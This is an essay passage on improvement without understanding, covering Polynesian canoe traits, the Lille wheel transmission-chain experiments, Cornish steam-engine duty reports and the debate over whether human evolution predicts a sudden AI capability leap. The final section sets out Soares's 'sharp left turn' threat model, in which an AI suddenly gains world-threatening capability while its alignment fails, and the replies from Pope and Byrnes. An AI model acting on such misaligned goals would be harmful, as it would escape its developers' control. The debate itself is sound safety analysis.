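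The distance between two island groups is the number of traits that only one group has, divided by the number that at least one has. If two groups have 40 traits each and share 30, they differ in 20 traits out of 50, so their distance is 0.4. One cultural group settled the region, beginning about 2,500 to 3,000 years ago, so a larger distance between its descendants should mean faster change.

Functional traits generally differed less between island groups than symbolic ones. An ordinary statistical test indicated that chance would almost never produce such a result, but the test assumes that the 55 pairs of island groups are independent, and each group appears in ten of them. Rogers and Ehrlich therefore shuffled the labels "functional" and "symbolic" among the traits 10,000 times and repeated the comparison. Only 56 of the shuffles gave a difference as extreme as the real one.

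They infer that selection was removing changes to the functional traits, a process biologists call negative or purifying selection. Simulations suggest that up to about half of the people on long voyages may have died, so a change that made a canoe slightly worse could have caused many deaths.

This kind of selection preserves a good design but doesn't explain how it became good. If better designs had kept appearing and spreading, we might have expected functional traits to change quickly. The settlers also reached these islands by canoe, so whatever first made their boats seaworthy happened before the period the study covers. Rogers and Ehrlich themselves suggest that canoes did not benefit from random innovations and changed conservatively, perhaps through changes that people carefully chose to make them work better. In that case, the builders guided the variation, and losses at sea at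 most eliminated their mistakes.

The test was also lenient. Rogers and Ehrlich predicted only that functional and symbolic traits would change at different rates, and would have taken a difference in either direction as a sign of selection. They also had no neutral baseline. They suggest that islanders may have used decoration to set themselves apart from their neighbours, which would make symbolic traits change unusually fast. Functional traits could then seem slow by comparison even if selection did little to slow their change. Beheim and Bell (2011), in *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania*, cite a similar objection by J. R. Skoyles that many random or directional processes could produce such a difference, and only a few of them involve selection.

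### Drowning, copying and borrowing

Even if selection did preserve the canoe designs, it may not have happened through drownings. Shennan's *Canoes and cultural evolution*, a commentary published with the original study, points out that people may have watched how different canoes performed and copied the ones that seemed to work better. This requires no deaths and could be much faster than waiting for bad boats to sink. The canoe data don't show which process occurred, and they are also consistent with builders having tried very few new things.

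Copying the best-performing canoe would be artificial selection, although the builders could still have no idea why one canoe is faster than another.

People seem to learn more from designs that are better than their own than from worse ones. In *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, Nakawake and Kobayashi (2022) asked participants to design virtual arrowheads, which could score up to about 1,000 points on each hunt. In the first round where participants could see other designs, those who saw only better designs averaged 822 points, those who saw only worse ones averaged 638, and those who worked alone averaged 626. In the next round the averages were 797, 627 and 639. Participants looked at the worse designs but gained little from them, even though simple computer programs could make use of the same information. This was only a computer task,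 but it suggests that canoes stayed good more because builders copied successful ones than because they avoided the designs of lost ones. Builders would also rarely have seen what went wrong with a boat that never came back.

Borrowing between islands causes a different problem. Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich used the canoe traits to reconstruct the islands' population history in a follow-up paper, *Inferring population histories using cultural data* (2009). They found signs of exchange between islands as well as migration, and got stronger results from functional traits than from symbolic ones.

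Gray, Bryant and Greenhill (2010), in *On the shape and fabric of human history*, checked the canoe traits against a family tree of the islands' languages, which should roughly follow the settlement history. They calculated how likely each trait's distribution would be if canoes had descended along the same tree. A score closer to zero means a better fit:

| Data | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|
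| Basic vocabulary | −2.89 |
| Symbolic canoe traits | −6.13 |
| Canoe traits assigned to islands at random | −6.30 |
| Functional canoe traits | −6.64 |

The comparison favored vocabulary, because the tree was built from it. Even so, functional traits fitted the tree no better than traits scattered at random would. Gray and colleagues attribute this to borrowing, since islanders copied good designs from each other, traded canoes and exchanged canoe builders. The large double-hulled *drua* of late eighteenth-century Fiji combined a design from Tonga and Uvea with a rig from Micronesia. In Fiji's Lau Group, the builders were the Lemaki, a clan of specialists from Tonga and Samoa.

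I think this is a serious problem for the original inference. If a good new design spreads to every island within a few generations, the islands' functional traits will be similar because they all changed together, and the small distances between them will not be evidence of slow change.

Beheim and Bell offer better evidence that canoes suited their surroundings. They merged or dropped many of the original traits, leaving 65, and compared 27 statistical models of which island groups had which traits. Models that combined settlement history with the islands' physical environment did much better overall than models with only one of these. Hawaii and New Zealand had the fewest traits, 24 and 23. New Zealand's trees were so large that a canoe no longer needed an outrigger or a second hull, and both eventually disappeared. The low counts may partly reflect what anthropologists chose to record,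 since they were mainly interested in designs that spread across Polynesia. But dropping the outrigger is a sensible response to bigger trees, and a builder could have thought of it without deaths at sea weeding out the worse designs.

Trade between islands added little to these models, which is hard to reconcile with the borrowing that Gray and colleagues describe. Beheim and Bell suspect that their own sample and coding may explain the discrepancy, because oral histories provide strong evidence that sailing rigs spread between already settled islands. More recently, *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* (Macdonald, Blanco-Portillo and colleagues, 2024) concluded that selection may have acted on canoe structure but is difficult to separate from biases in what people copy.

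### The wheel experiment

Nobody recorded what the canoe builders understood, or most of what they tried and abandoned, but experimenters can record both. They often use transmission chains, like those in the hand-axe copying experiment. Maxime Derex and three colleagues ran the best-known test of improvement without understanding in Lille, France, and published it in 2019. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, who later ran their own version, call it the Lille experiment in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024).

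The task was to make a wheel roll down a one-metre sloping track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels. Two properties determined the wheel's speed:

- Moment of inertia, or how hard it is to get the wheel spinning. It is lowest when all four weights are close to the axle.
- The position of the centre of mass. If the top and right-hand weights sit further out than the others, the wheel starts off unbalanced in the direction of travel and accelerates better at first.

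Moving a weight outwards to unbalance the wheel also makes it harder to spin, so the best wheel is a compromise.

Each chain had five participants, who each had five attempts. They set the weights on a computer, an experimenter moved the real ones to match, and the screen showed the wheel's speed. Everyone after the first participant could see the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. Participants earned more for faster wheels, and their pay also depended on how well the next person did.

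After the fifth attempt, participants took a test of understanding. They looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Half of the pairs differed in inertia and half in centre of mass. Someone guessing at random would get about 3.3 right.

Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first participant to 145.7 for the fifth, which cut the descent from about 29 seconds to 25. That gain is roughly 70% of the difference between the first participant's average and the maximum of about 154. The average test score went from 4.60 to 4.47, with no sign of improvement, though the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a gain of about one point over the whole chain.

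### Why passing on theories did not help

In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. Speeds rose at about the same rate as before, apparently mainly because most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 people who inherited one, 15 learned something correct about inertia only, 17 about the centre of mass only, and 6 about both. The other 18 got nothing relevant.

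A half-right theory also narrowed what people tried. Those who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they saw little of what an unbalanced wheel could do. They did better on the test's inertia questions and worse on the others. People who inherited a theory about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. Some participants without any theory happened to build only balanced wheels, and their understanding was uneven in the same way as the inertia group's. This suggests that the theories did harm mainly by limiting people's experience.

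Because the wheel had only two properties to learn about, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In a tool with dozens of relevant properties, a theory that draws attention to one could easily do more harm than good. The experiment does not show that a correct theory would be useless, however. The six people who inherited a full theory built compact but unbalanced wheels, which is roughly the right compromise, but six is too few to tell how much the theory helped. Participants at the end of the theory chains also understood the wheel slightly better than those at the end of the other chains.

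### Did the participants understand more than the test showed?

In 2021 François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon published a partial replication and drew a very different conclusion. According to Högberg and colleagues, the Lyon team thinks that cumulative improvement depends on technical reasoning, an ability to think without words about the physical properties of objects and to apply what one learns to new situations. They found that reproducing a predecessor's wheel could improve a person's technical reasoning. People who worked on the wheel without learning from anyone else also came to understand it better, while people who did not actively engage with it understood it less well.

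The Lyon conclusion is compatible with the speeds and test scores from Lille. Participants could have needed some reasoning at every step even if nobody understood the wheel better than the person before. The first and last participants in Lille all scored above chance. Because people started with some understanding, the experiment can show that the wheel can improve without their understanding it better, but not that it can improve without any understanding at all.

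Högberg and colleagues ran a third version in Gothenburg, with 90 participants in 18 chains. In a third of the chains, an experimenter asked participants to explain their reasoning as they worked. In another third, participants passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. Neither change affected the results much. Wheels got faster along the chains, as they had in Lille and Lyon, and scores on the ten-pair test were again only weakly related to wheel speed.

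But participants in all the chains also wrote theories, which the researchers graded from 0 to 4. Grades rose by about 0.4 per generation over the first four generations, and people who wrote better theories tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the ten-pair test was the wrong measure, because participants had practised building wheels while the test asked them to compare pictures of them.

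This criticism is reasonable and weakens the claim that understanding did not improve, but their own measure has problems too. Each participant after the first could read the previous theory, so later theories may be better partly because people copied a good sentence and added to it. Theories and speeds both improved along the chains, so they could be correlated even if neither affected the other. The estimate also leaves out the fifth generation, whose theories were worse. Högberg and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of motivation, since these participants knew nobody would use what they wrote.

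They also doubt that the wheel can stand in for the bows and boats of early humans. Participants moved sliders on a screen, and many did not notice the real wheel at first. The participants had learned some physics at school. They could not invent anything, since they could move four weights but could not add a spoke or change the material.

### How much the task did for them

Some of the improvement probably came from the participants' physical intuition. They tended to put the centre of mass in the middle of the wheel or towards the upper right, where it helps, and so avoided many of the worst wheels. The Lille team agrees that this intuition sped up the improvement, but could not tell whether it came from schooling, experience with similar objects or something innate.

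The small number of possible wheels must also have helped. Suppose people had picked wheels at random and kept a record of the fastest. The best of n random wheels is, on average, faster than a fraction n/(n + 1) of all possible wheels. One person's five attempts would produce a wheel better than about 83% of the possibilities, and a chain's 25 attempts would produce one better than about 96%. So a chain could improve even if its members only compared two speeds and kept the faster wheel.

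This calculation is generous in one respect, because participants in Lille passed on their last two wheels, which were not always their best. A wheel in the top 4% might also be much slower than the fastest possible wheel. Without chains of randomly chosen wheels for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from reasoning and how much from the search being easy.

The Lille team deliberately chose a simple system, reasoning that people who fail to understand a wheel with two relevant properties are unlikely to understand a bow with many more. That seems right, but a simple system is also easier to improve without understanding it. Presumably very few of the possible ways to build a canoe produce a seaworthy one, so a canoe better than 96% of the possibilities might still sink.

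The wheel was easy in other ways too. Participants got an exact score after every attempt, whereas the outcome of a canoe voyage depends on the weather and the crew as well as the boat. They could also copy a predecessor's wheel perfectly, because the screen showed the position of every weight. Copying is less exact in real craftsmanship. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) reports that when people made clay figurines, each copying the previous person's, the copying error was about 8% for experts and 15% for everyone else. Errors of that size could wipe out many small gains.

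It is also unclear whether a chain of participants was needed to improve the wheel. The Lille experiment did not include single participants with 25 attempts each, so one persistent person might have done just as well. In that case, the result would not count as cumulative culture in the strict sense. Derex and colleagues argue that this comparison would not be straightforward, because a lone learner gets more practice and doesn't lose information at each handover, but may lose interest.

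Still, the main finding looks solid. People who misunderstood the wheel, many of whom wrote down a wrong theory of it, collectively made it a good deal faster. Derex and colleagues go further and say that cumulative culture needs only selective copying of successful solutions. But everyone in the wheel experiments also knew that the goal was speed and chose each new wheel in the hope that it would be faster, so the variation was guided even when the ideas behind it were wrong. The wheel lacked a designer only in the sense that hardly anyone understood why the best designs worked. The experimenters had set the goal in advance and supplied a numerical measure of progress. Canoe builders had no such measure, but they presumably wanted their boats to return safely.

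## Cornish steam engines: improvement by many designers

In the wheel experiments, the researchers gave participants an exact score for every wheel. The owners of copper and tin mines in Cornwall, in the far south-west of England, began scoring their steam pumping engines in 1811. Every month they published how much water the engines had raised for the coal they burned, and over the next three decades the average engine's performance more than doubled. An engineer designed each change, but nobody planned the whole sequence. Researchers can also use the published figures to check whether people copied the engines that worked best.

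### Coal, water and duty

Cornish mines flooded as they went deeper, so they needed powerful pumps. In Thomas Newcomen's 1712 engine, steam filled a cylinder and then condensed, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the empty space. The cylinder had to heat up and cool down at every stroke, which wasted a lot of coal. The waste hardly mattered at a coal mine, but Cornish mines had to bring their coal from Wales by sea.

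Engineers compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water that an engine raised by one foot for each bushel of coal:

duty = (weight of water per stroke × length of stroke × number of strokes) / bushels of coal

Suppose an engine lifts 50,000 lb of water 8 feet at each stroke, makes 200,000 strokes in a month and burns 2,000 bushels of coal. Its duty is 40 million foot-pounds per bushel.

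*Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) traces the early gains. John Smeaton built a small model of a Newcomen engine, varied one component at a time, and in 1772 produced a full-sized engine with a duty of 9.45 million, almost twice the previous level. James Watt's design, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. His pumping engines reached 18 million at first and later 26 million.

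Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, charged mines a third of the money they saved on coal. They also refused to license the patent, which was broad enough to block rival improvements. Jonathan Hornblower, who had developed a two-cylinder engine in 1781, could not improve it much further. Some mines put up unlicensed engines, but the courts upheld the patent in 1799.

Watt's patent expired in 1800, and Cornish mines stopped ordering engines from Boulton and Watt. The mine owners were content with their lower bills and neglected their engines, and there was no burst of invention. By 1811 a typical engine did only about 20 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal, less than Watt's design could do.

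### Thirty years of published figures

In 1811 a group of mine managers, known as captains, hired one of their own, Joel Lean, to report on the engines every month. They wanted to identify the best methods quickly and to make engineers compete. Lean's Engine Reporter listed each engine's dimensions, load, strokes, coal consumption and duty, along with the name of its engineer. Lean's sons took over after his death, and publication continued until 1904.

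In 1812 Richard Trevithick built an engine that became the model for the Cornish type. It was essentially a Watt engine running on high-pressure steam. A valve let steam into the cylinder for only the first part of the stroke. The trapped steam then expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way, so each charge did more work. Watt had patented this idea in 1782, but it saves little coal at low pressure. Trevithick did not patent the new engine, so anyone could copy it.

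Other engineers raised the pressure further, cut off the steam earlier in the stroke, enlarged the boilers, improved the valves and wrapped the cylinders to keep the heat in. William Pole, who published a treatise on these engines in 1844, found the changes so gradual that it was hard to say who had made each one, or when. The table combines Pole's figures for 1821 and the early 1840s with others that Nuvolari collected.

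| Date | Typical or average duty (millions) | Duty of the leading engines (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1772 (Smeaton) | – | 9.45 |
| Late 18th century (Watt) | – | 26 |
| 1811 | about 20 | – |
| 1821 | 28 | 47 |
| Late 1820s | – | over 80 |
| Early 1840s | over 50 | over 100 |

These numbers are somewhat too high, though the errors are too small to account for a doubling. According to *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004), the Leans calculated the weight of water from the size of the pumps, which were not always full, and so probably overstated it by 4% to 10%. A bushel of Welsh coal also weighed about 94 lb, not the 84 lb that engineers usually assumed, so comparisons with Smeaton's engines overstate the performance of Cornish ones by roughly a tenth. An engineer could cheat by making an engine take shorter strokes than the reporter assumed. But only the reporter could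 unlock the stroke counter, and John Taylor, a leading mine owner, found that the savings in the mines' account books matched the reported progress.

Engineers elsewhere found the figures hard to believe. In 1838 G. H. Palmer used the accepted theory of heat to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, although the best Cornish engines had passed 80 million about ten years earlier. The theory was wrong, and Cornish engineers, like the canoe builders, were improving something that nobody could yet fully explain.

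Nuvolari also calculated how much duty varied between engines, relative to the average. The variation peaked in the late 1810s, around 1830 and in the early 1840s, as the best engines pulled ahead of the rest. After the first two peaks the other engines caught up, as we would expect if engineers were copying the best ones. After the third peak, the gap closed mainly because the best engines got worse.

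An engineer could not have rebuilt the best engine from the tables alone. They omitted the steam pressure until the late 1840s and never gave the point at which the valve cut off the steam. Engineers learned such details by talking to each other and visiting engines. The Reporter may have helped mainly by showing them which engines were worth visiting.

It is harder to show that publication caused the improvement. High-pressure engines arrived at almost the same time, and copper mining was expanding, which gave engineers many new engines to experiment on. Reporting was also voluntary, and the reports covered only about half of the known pumping engines in 1834, 40% in 1838 and 13% in 1864. They included more of the large engines, where saving fuel mattered most. Still, publication probably sped up progress, since engineers had been free of Watt's patent for eleven years before 1811 and had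 achieved little.

### Why rivals shared their designs

The economist Robert Allen calls it "collective invention" when competing firms in an industry freely tell each other how their equipment is built and how well it performs. Nuvolari gives three main reasons why this happened in Cornwall. Nobody could predict from theory how a new engine would perform, so pooled experience was valuable. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Mines also hired engineers for one job at a time, and publishing an engine's good performance helped its engineer find the next job.

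Resentment of Boulton and Watt also made patents unpopular. According to Nuvolari, *Data for engineering design*, Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4% in the years up to 1812 to 0.9% in 1813 to 1852, when Cornish engines were the most efficient in the country. Most mine owners waited for Arthur Woolf's 1804 patent on a two-cylinder engine to expire before they installed one. Woolf did not patent his later invention, a valve that made engines much easier to operate.

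People planned the contest that improved the Cornish engine, although nobody planned the engine itself. The mine captains encouraged engineers to save coal by publishing the engines' duty, much as published benchmark scores now encourage AI developers to improve particular abilities. Taylor also offered prizes for specific inventions, such as water meters for boilers.

Duty was an imperfect measure of what the mine owners wanted, however. By the 1840s the best engines used steam at about 50 pounds per square inch, and each opening of the valve gave the piston and pump rods a violent shock. A local newspaper, the West Briton, argued that the coal saved by raising duty above 70 million was not worth the extra wear and breakages. Engineers began to accept a lower duty in return for engines that lasted longer.

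After about thirty years of improvement, average duty fell from the late 1840s, probably for more than one reason. Copper mining declined, and many mines stopped paying for reports. Pole had warned that duty would fall without the stimulus of publication.

### Testing theories of technological evolution

The historian George Basalla set out a theory of technological evolution in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988). The philosopher Brey explains in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process* (2008) that Basalla likens a type of artefact to a species. In this theory, new artefacts resemble earlier ones, and people select among them for economic, military, social and cultural reasons. Basalla accepts that people consciously make the variants as well as choose between them, so he compares the process to breeding rather than natural selection.

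Cornish engines mostly fit this account. Trevithick changed Watt's design in one main respect, and mine owners selected engines for fuel costs, price, upkeep and freedom from patents. But engineers also improved engines that were already running, for example by wrapping the cylinder, so average duty could rise without anyone building a new engine. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whose theory Brey also discusses, treats techniques as what evolves. His theory fits the wrapped cylinders better, because wrapping could spread from mine to mine on old engines as well as new ones.

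The economist W. Brian Arthur is more concerned with where new designs come from. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), he argues that new technologies are combinations of existing ones. Trevithick's engine is a good example because it joined Watt's condenser to high-pressure steam. The idea is less helpful for the next thirty years, when much of the improvement came from higher pressures, better proportions and less wasted heat. The theory would rule out very little if each of these changes counted as a new combination.

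Technologies that can be combined and modified do not necessarily keep improving, either. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025) simulates societies, representing the technology available to each as one string of ones and zeros and its needs and goals as another. A society gains more resources when the two strings match closely, and it uses those resources to change either string. A longer string of needs offers larger rewards, but a poor match carries a larger penalty as the technology becomes more complex.

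About 98% of the model's runs ended because resources ran out. Unlimited growth was rare and required some random change as well as fairly strong selection on both technology and needs. The 98% figure depends on the model's rules and settings, so it is not an estimate for real societies. But the Cornish engine also stopped improving around the time the industry that paid for it began to shrink.

Brey suggests that designers relate to artefacts much as breeders relate to animals. Like rabbit breeders, designers have only partial control over how their work turns out, and they have even less over whether people will want it. For example, James Sims patented another two-cylinder engine in 1841. The first engine built to this design had the second-best duty in the Reporter, but other engineers and mine owners avoided the design because of the patent. Brey acknowledges that foresight plays a much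 larger part in new designs than in new biological variants.

The anthropologist Robert Aunger goes further than the others and treats even invention as a random mutation of ideas. This is hard to reconcile with Cornish engineers moving towards higher pressure for three decades because they expected it to save coal. Aunger could reply that the engineers also had many bad ideas and rejected them before building anything, since on this theory people first try out variants in their minds. That may be so, but we can't check it from the engine records.

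### Objections to calling it evolution

A familiar objection is that engineers aim their changes at a goal. Madsen Pirie of the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, replies that inventors cannot see their target, so even an informed design is a guess about what will work. Cornish engineers sometimes guessed wrong. In 1825 one of Woolf's two-cylinder engines competed against a single-cylinder engine at the Wheal Alfred mine. Both achieved a duty of about 42 million, and engineers abandoned Woolf's design because it cost more to build and maintain.

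This reply shows that selection is still needed, but not that the variation is blind. Pirie accepts that purpose improves the odds, and adds that it lets people reject an idea before building it. Purpose also lets people tamper with the test. Pirie's example is a failing firm that lobbies the government for protection, and an engineer who secretly shortened an engine's stroke would be doing something similar.

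Engineers can also easily borrow ideas or parts from unrelated machines, whereas a bird cannot acquire gills from a fish. Such borrowing is compatible with an evolutionary account, since bacteria can acquire genes from distant relatives. But it makes family trees less reliable, as it did for the Polynesian canoes, and allows a technology to change a great deal in one step.

Another difference is that engineers pass on what they learn from using a machine. Cornish engines ran day and night, and many faults appeared only after long use. Sims recalled sleepless nights repairing engines and boilers that were too weak for high-pressure steam. Engineers could then make the next engine stronger, whereas animals do not pass on the muscle they gain from exercise. In the Price equation, such improvements fall under the transmission term, not the selection term.

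Fitness can also come to mean only "whatever spread", the same problem that arose with "better" versions of a tool. Brey describes fitness as a propensity to reproduce. This helps a little, because a promising design can fail to spread through bad luck, but we still need to know what made the design promising.

In Cornwall we can at least test the claim that people copied efficient engines more often, because the Leans measured an engine's duty whether or not anyone copied it. The claim seems to have been broadly true, with exceptions such as Sims's patented engine.

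It was much less true in Lancashire, where coal was cheap and cotton mills mostly kept Watt's low-pressure design into the 1840s. This may have been sensible at first, but by 1841 the high-pressure engine was spreading more slowly than its merits justified. Nuvolari's figures from a price list of that year imply that a high-pressure mill engine saved about 15 tons of coal per horsepower each year, for less than £1 a year in extra capital costs. It would have paid for itself wherever coal cost more than a little over a shilling a ton, and even low-grade coal cost more than that at the pithead.

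### Does technology become more complex?

Many writers on cultural evolution assume that technology becomes more complex over time. Vaesen and Houkes (2017), in *Complexity and technological evolution*, argue that hardly anyone has measured this properly. They list nine definitions of complexity, based on things like the number of parts, the number of steps and how hard a skill is to learn. A technology can be more complex by one definition and less complex by another. For example, an automatic gearbox has more parts than a manual one but is simpler to use.

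The data they found are few and mixed. European recipes have gained ingredients and steps since the Middle Ages, and patented inventions seem to contain more elements than they used to. Computer programs tend to get longer, but not consistently more tangled. In a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores, the median number of blows needed to make a stone artefact stayed the same for about 95,000 years. In 1986 a British manufacturer replaced a shop scale with one that did the same job with far fewer parts.

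Vaesen and Houkes conclude that there is too little evidence to say whether technology generally becomes more complex. Basalla's histories do not settle the question, because they show only that new machines build on old ones. Vaesen and Houkes suggest that researchers could study other trends instead, such as efficiency. Duty, which measures a steam engine's efficiency, rose steeply in Cornwall even though most engineers there chose one-cylinder engines over two-cylinder ones.

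## The human brain: does one evolved leap predict another?

Unlike hand-axes, canoes and steam engines, the human brain had no maker who wanted it to work. It lacked a designer in all three senses, because its mutations arose without regard to whether they would help, no one understood the results, and no one planned the direction. Writers on AI conclude from this that a process without foresight can produce intelligence. They also conclude that AI may suddenly become far more capable, because humans did, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

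### What the human case proves

Masley (2026) states the first conclusion in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*. Masley thinks many people accept evolution without accepting what it implies. If evolution was unguided, a blind process built everything about how people think out of physical parts, in small steps. Yet people still talk as if real understanding or creativity needed something more.

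Masley argues against a non-physical ingredient in the mind. Natural selection could have used one only if it affected how well organisms reproduced. An influence that strong should show up in experiments, and physicists have found none. A non-physical mind that acted on a neuron would also seem to create energy or momentum out of nothing.

The human brain shows that a process with no understanding of intelligence can produce it, so AI developers may not need to understand intelligence before they can build it. Readers who believe that something guided evolution won't accept this argument.

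We can infer very little from human evolution about how much time or how many attempts it takes to produce intelligence. Evolution took billions of years to produce human minds, and we don't know on how many planets life began but never got that far. AI training also works differently from mutation. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how to change each of a network's adjustable numbers to reduce its errors, then moves them all slightly in that direction. That should take far fewer attempts than blind variation, but we can't tell from this how fast AI will improve.

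### The "sharp left turn"

People 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today. They made stone tools, and their descendants have landed on the Moon. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), points out that this did not require many generations of killing off the least successful rocket engineers. Brains that had evolved for other purposes turned out to be good enough. Soares expects something similar from AI:

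1. Natural selection improved animal brains slowly for a very long time.
2. In one species, capability then rose far faster than genes could change.
3. AI training resembles natural selection, since both improve a system through many small adjustments.
4. So at some point AI capability may also rise suddenly, in fields far from anything in the training.

Soares calls this rise a "sharp left turn", and thinks it could give one AI system enough mastery of physics, bioengineering and psychology to threaten the world. The rise need not involve recursive self-improvement, since humans overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

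Soares also predicts that alignment, meaning how well a system's goals match what its developers want, will fail at the same moment. Many different tasks reward the same habits of accurate thinking, so training keeps pushing a system towards them. Soares sees no comparable force pushing it towards the goals its developers intended.

### Pope's objection

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that humans leapt ahead but rejects premise 3. On Pope's account, the leap had a cause that AI development lacks:

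- An animal learns throughout its life, and its brain goes through an enormous number of small changes.
- When it dies, what it learned disappears. Only its genes reach the next generation, and selection changes those very slowly.
- Culture let humans pass on part of what they had learned, so each generation could build on the last.
- Learning is so much faster than genetic change that progress sped up enormously once some of it could accumulate.
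- AI developers already keep what their systems learn, so no similar store of wasted learning is waiting for someone to use it.

In terms of the Price equation, culture let learned improvements enter the transmission term.

Pope roughly estimates the difference in speed. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that selection on genes makes one. Even if culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The estimate is very crude because it treats a change in one brain as equal to a round of selection across a whole species. But if it were a thousand times too high, culture would still advance about 100 times as fast as biological evolution.

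AI developers put much of their computing power into a single large model, which retains what it learned, rather than training millions of small models, deleting them all and keeping only a slightly better recipe. They often train the next model from scratch, but Pope argues that this wastes comparatively little because each leading model uses much more computing power than the one before. For example, if each model uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + …, or about 11%, of the newest model's computing power, so even reusing their training perfectly would be a small gain.

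Researchers have also tried an arrangement closer to evolution's, with a fast learning process inside a slower one. Pope cites a method that spent 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner process. Later work removed almost all of that inner learning and got about the same performance.

Pope concludes that forecasters should stop using evolution as evidence about AI altogether. For comparison, Pope imagines a car company run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps. Its cars sometimes explode, but sensible carmakers can learn nothing from that.

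Pope does think AI progress could become very fast in other ways. AIs might contribute more to AI research than people do, or seek out new data that teaches them useful skills. Pope expects either change to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

### Was passing on knowledge enough?

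The hand-axe record fits this account badly. If toolmakers learned from one another, as most researchers think, they passed on skills for more than a million years while their tools improved little. The ability to hand down knowledge, then, can't have been enough by itself to produce steady improvement. Cumulative culture may have begun only about 600,000 years ago.

Other animals also pass things on to the next generation. Their young imitate them, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when a monkey performs a hand action and when it watches another do so, which suggests a fair capacity for imitation. If passing on more knowledge was so valuable, it is odd that the ability to do so took so long to evolve.

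Pope could reply that these channels are far weaker than speech, which can also pass on the reasons behind a method. This is plausible and would save most of Pope's argument, since the amount of knowledge transmitted would then be what mattered.

But culture may have done more than let people pass on more knowledge. Ideas vary and spread, and people keep some and drop others, so culture is itself an evolutionary process that runs across many brains and outlasts them. It could have taken off as a fire does once each burning piece ignites more than one other. In that case a small change could have had a very large effect, even if the capacity to pass on knowledge was already very old. We don't know which account is right. Pope's conclusion requires us to understand the cause of the human leap well enough to be sure that AI development lacks it, and we probably don't.

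### How much one case can tell us

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues more generally that the history we observe should make us worry at least slightly more about a sudden leap in AI. If civilisation had instead developed through steady gains over millions of years, and people consciously tried to leave as many descendants as possible, most of us would worry less.

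That seems correct, but the amount could be tiny. Soares calls humans "the one real example of intelligence being developed", and a single example supports very different forecasts depending on what counts as a trial. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success from a short record as (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). If human evolution was one trial that produced one leap, the chance of a leap next time is 2/3. If 1,000 lineages of animals with sizeable brains each count as a trial, and only one leapt, the chance is about 0.2%. Both calculations also assume that AI training is another trial of the same kind, which Pope denies.

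Another difficulty is that anyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve will find that it evolved on their own planet, even if it almost never does. Our existence therefore proves that a blind process can produce intelligence, but it gives almost no evidence of how likely that is.

The speed of the leap is somewhat better evidence, because a species whose abilities rose steadily over 100 million years could eventually have asked the same question. But a species that rises quickly is likely to reach that point first, and may then stop others from following. Observers should therefore expect to find a fairly sharp leap in their own past, even if slow rises would be more common without such competition.

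### Would AI that learns on its own open a new gap?

Pope's claim that AI developers have already closed the gap is also open to question. In a comment on Pope's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that AI could take off quickly if someone got language models to learn stably on their own. Byrnes developed the idea in a 2025 review of the debate.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. The genome is more like the code that developers write, and a person's lifetime of learning is more like the training. But Byrnes thinks Pope leaves out much of what makes human knowledge grow. People have to produce and share ideas, but they also have to pick out the good ones and keep building on them.

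Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. They would need no new data, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could also improve by itself, but it relied on the rules of the game to determine who had won. Law, business and military strategy have no comparable rules for determining success.

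In early 2025 Byrnes thought that public AI models could not, to any significant degree, select good ideas and build on them without human help, but warned that this could change at any moment. Mathematics is a special case because software can check each step of a formal proof, so AI can practise on proofs much as AlphaZero practised on chess. It is hard to know how well that skill would carry over to fields where nothing can check the answer.

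Building on what a system has learned may be the harder part. Erden (2025) argues in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that current neural networks destroy old knowledge when they learn something new. Training fits the network to its current examples, even if it then does worse on earlier ones. Developers can mix old examples in with the new, but Erden expects this to become impractical as the number of examples grows. A chatbot can use new information within a conversation, but this doesn't change the underlying network.

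This looks much like the limit Pope describes in animals. Many copies of a model may each work something out during a day's use, and most of it is lost when the conversation closes. If developers found a way to combine all of those lessons in one model, capability might jump. Less is lost than in animals, because companies can save transcripts and train later models on them. The size of any jump would depend on how much useful learning is now lost, which none of these writers estimates.

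Learning of this kind differs from recursive self-improvement. Early humans did not breed cleverer children or rewire their own brains, yet their descendants went from stone tools to nuclear weapons. AI systems have mostly improved because people used larger networks, more data and better training methods. Byrnes expects the change to autonomous learning to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. That would give developers some time to react, though Byrnes doubts they would use it well.

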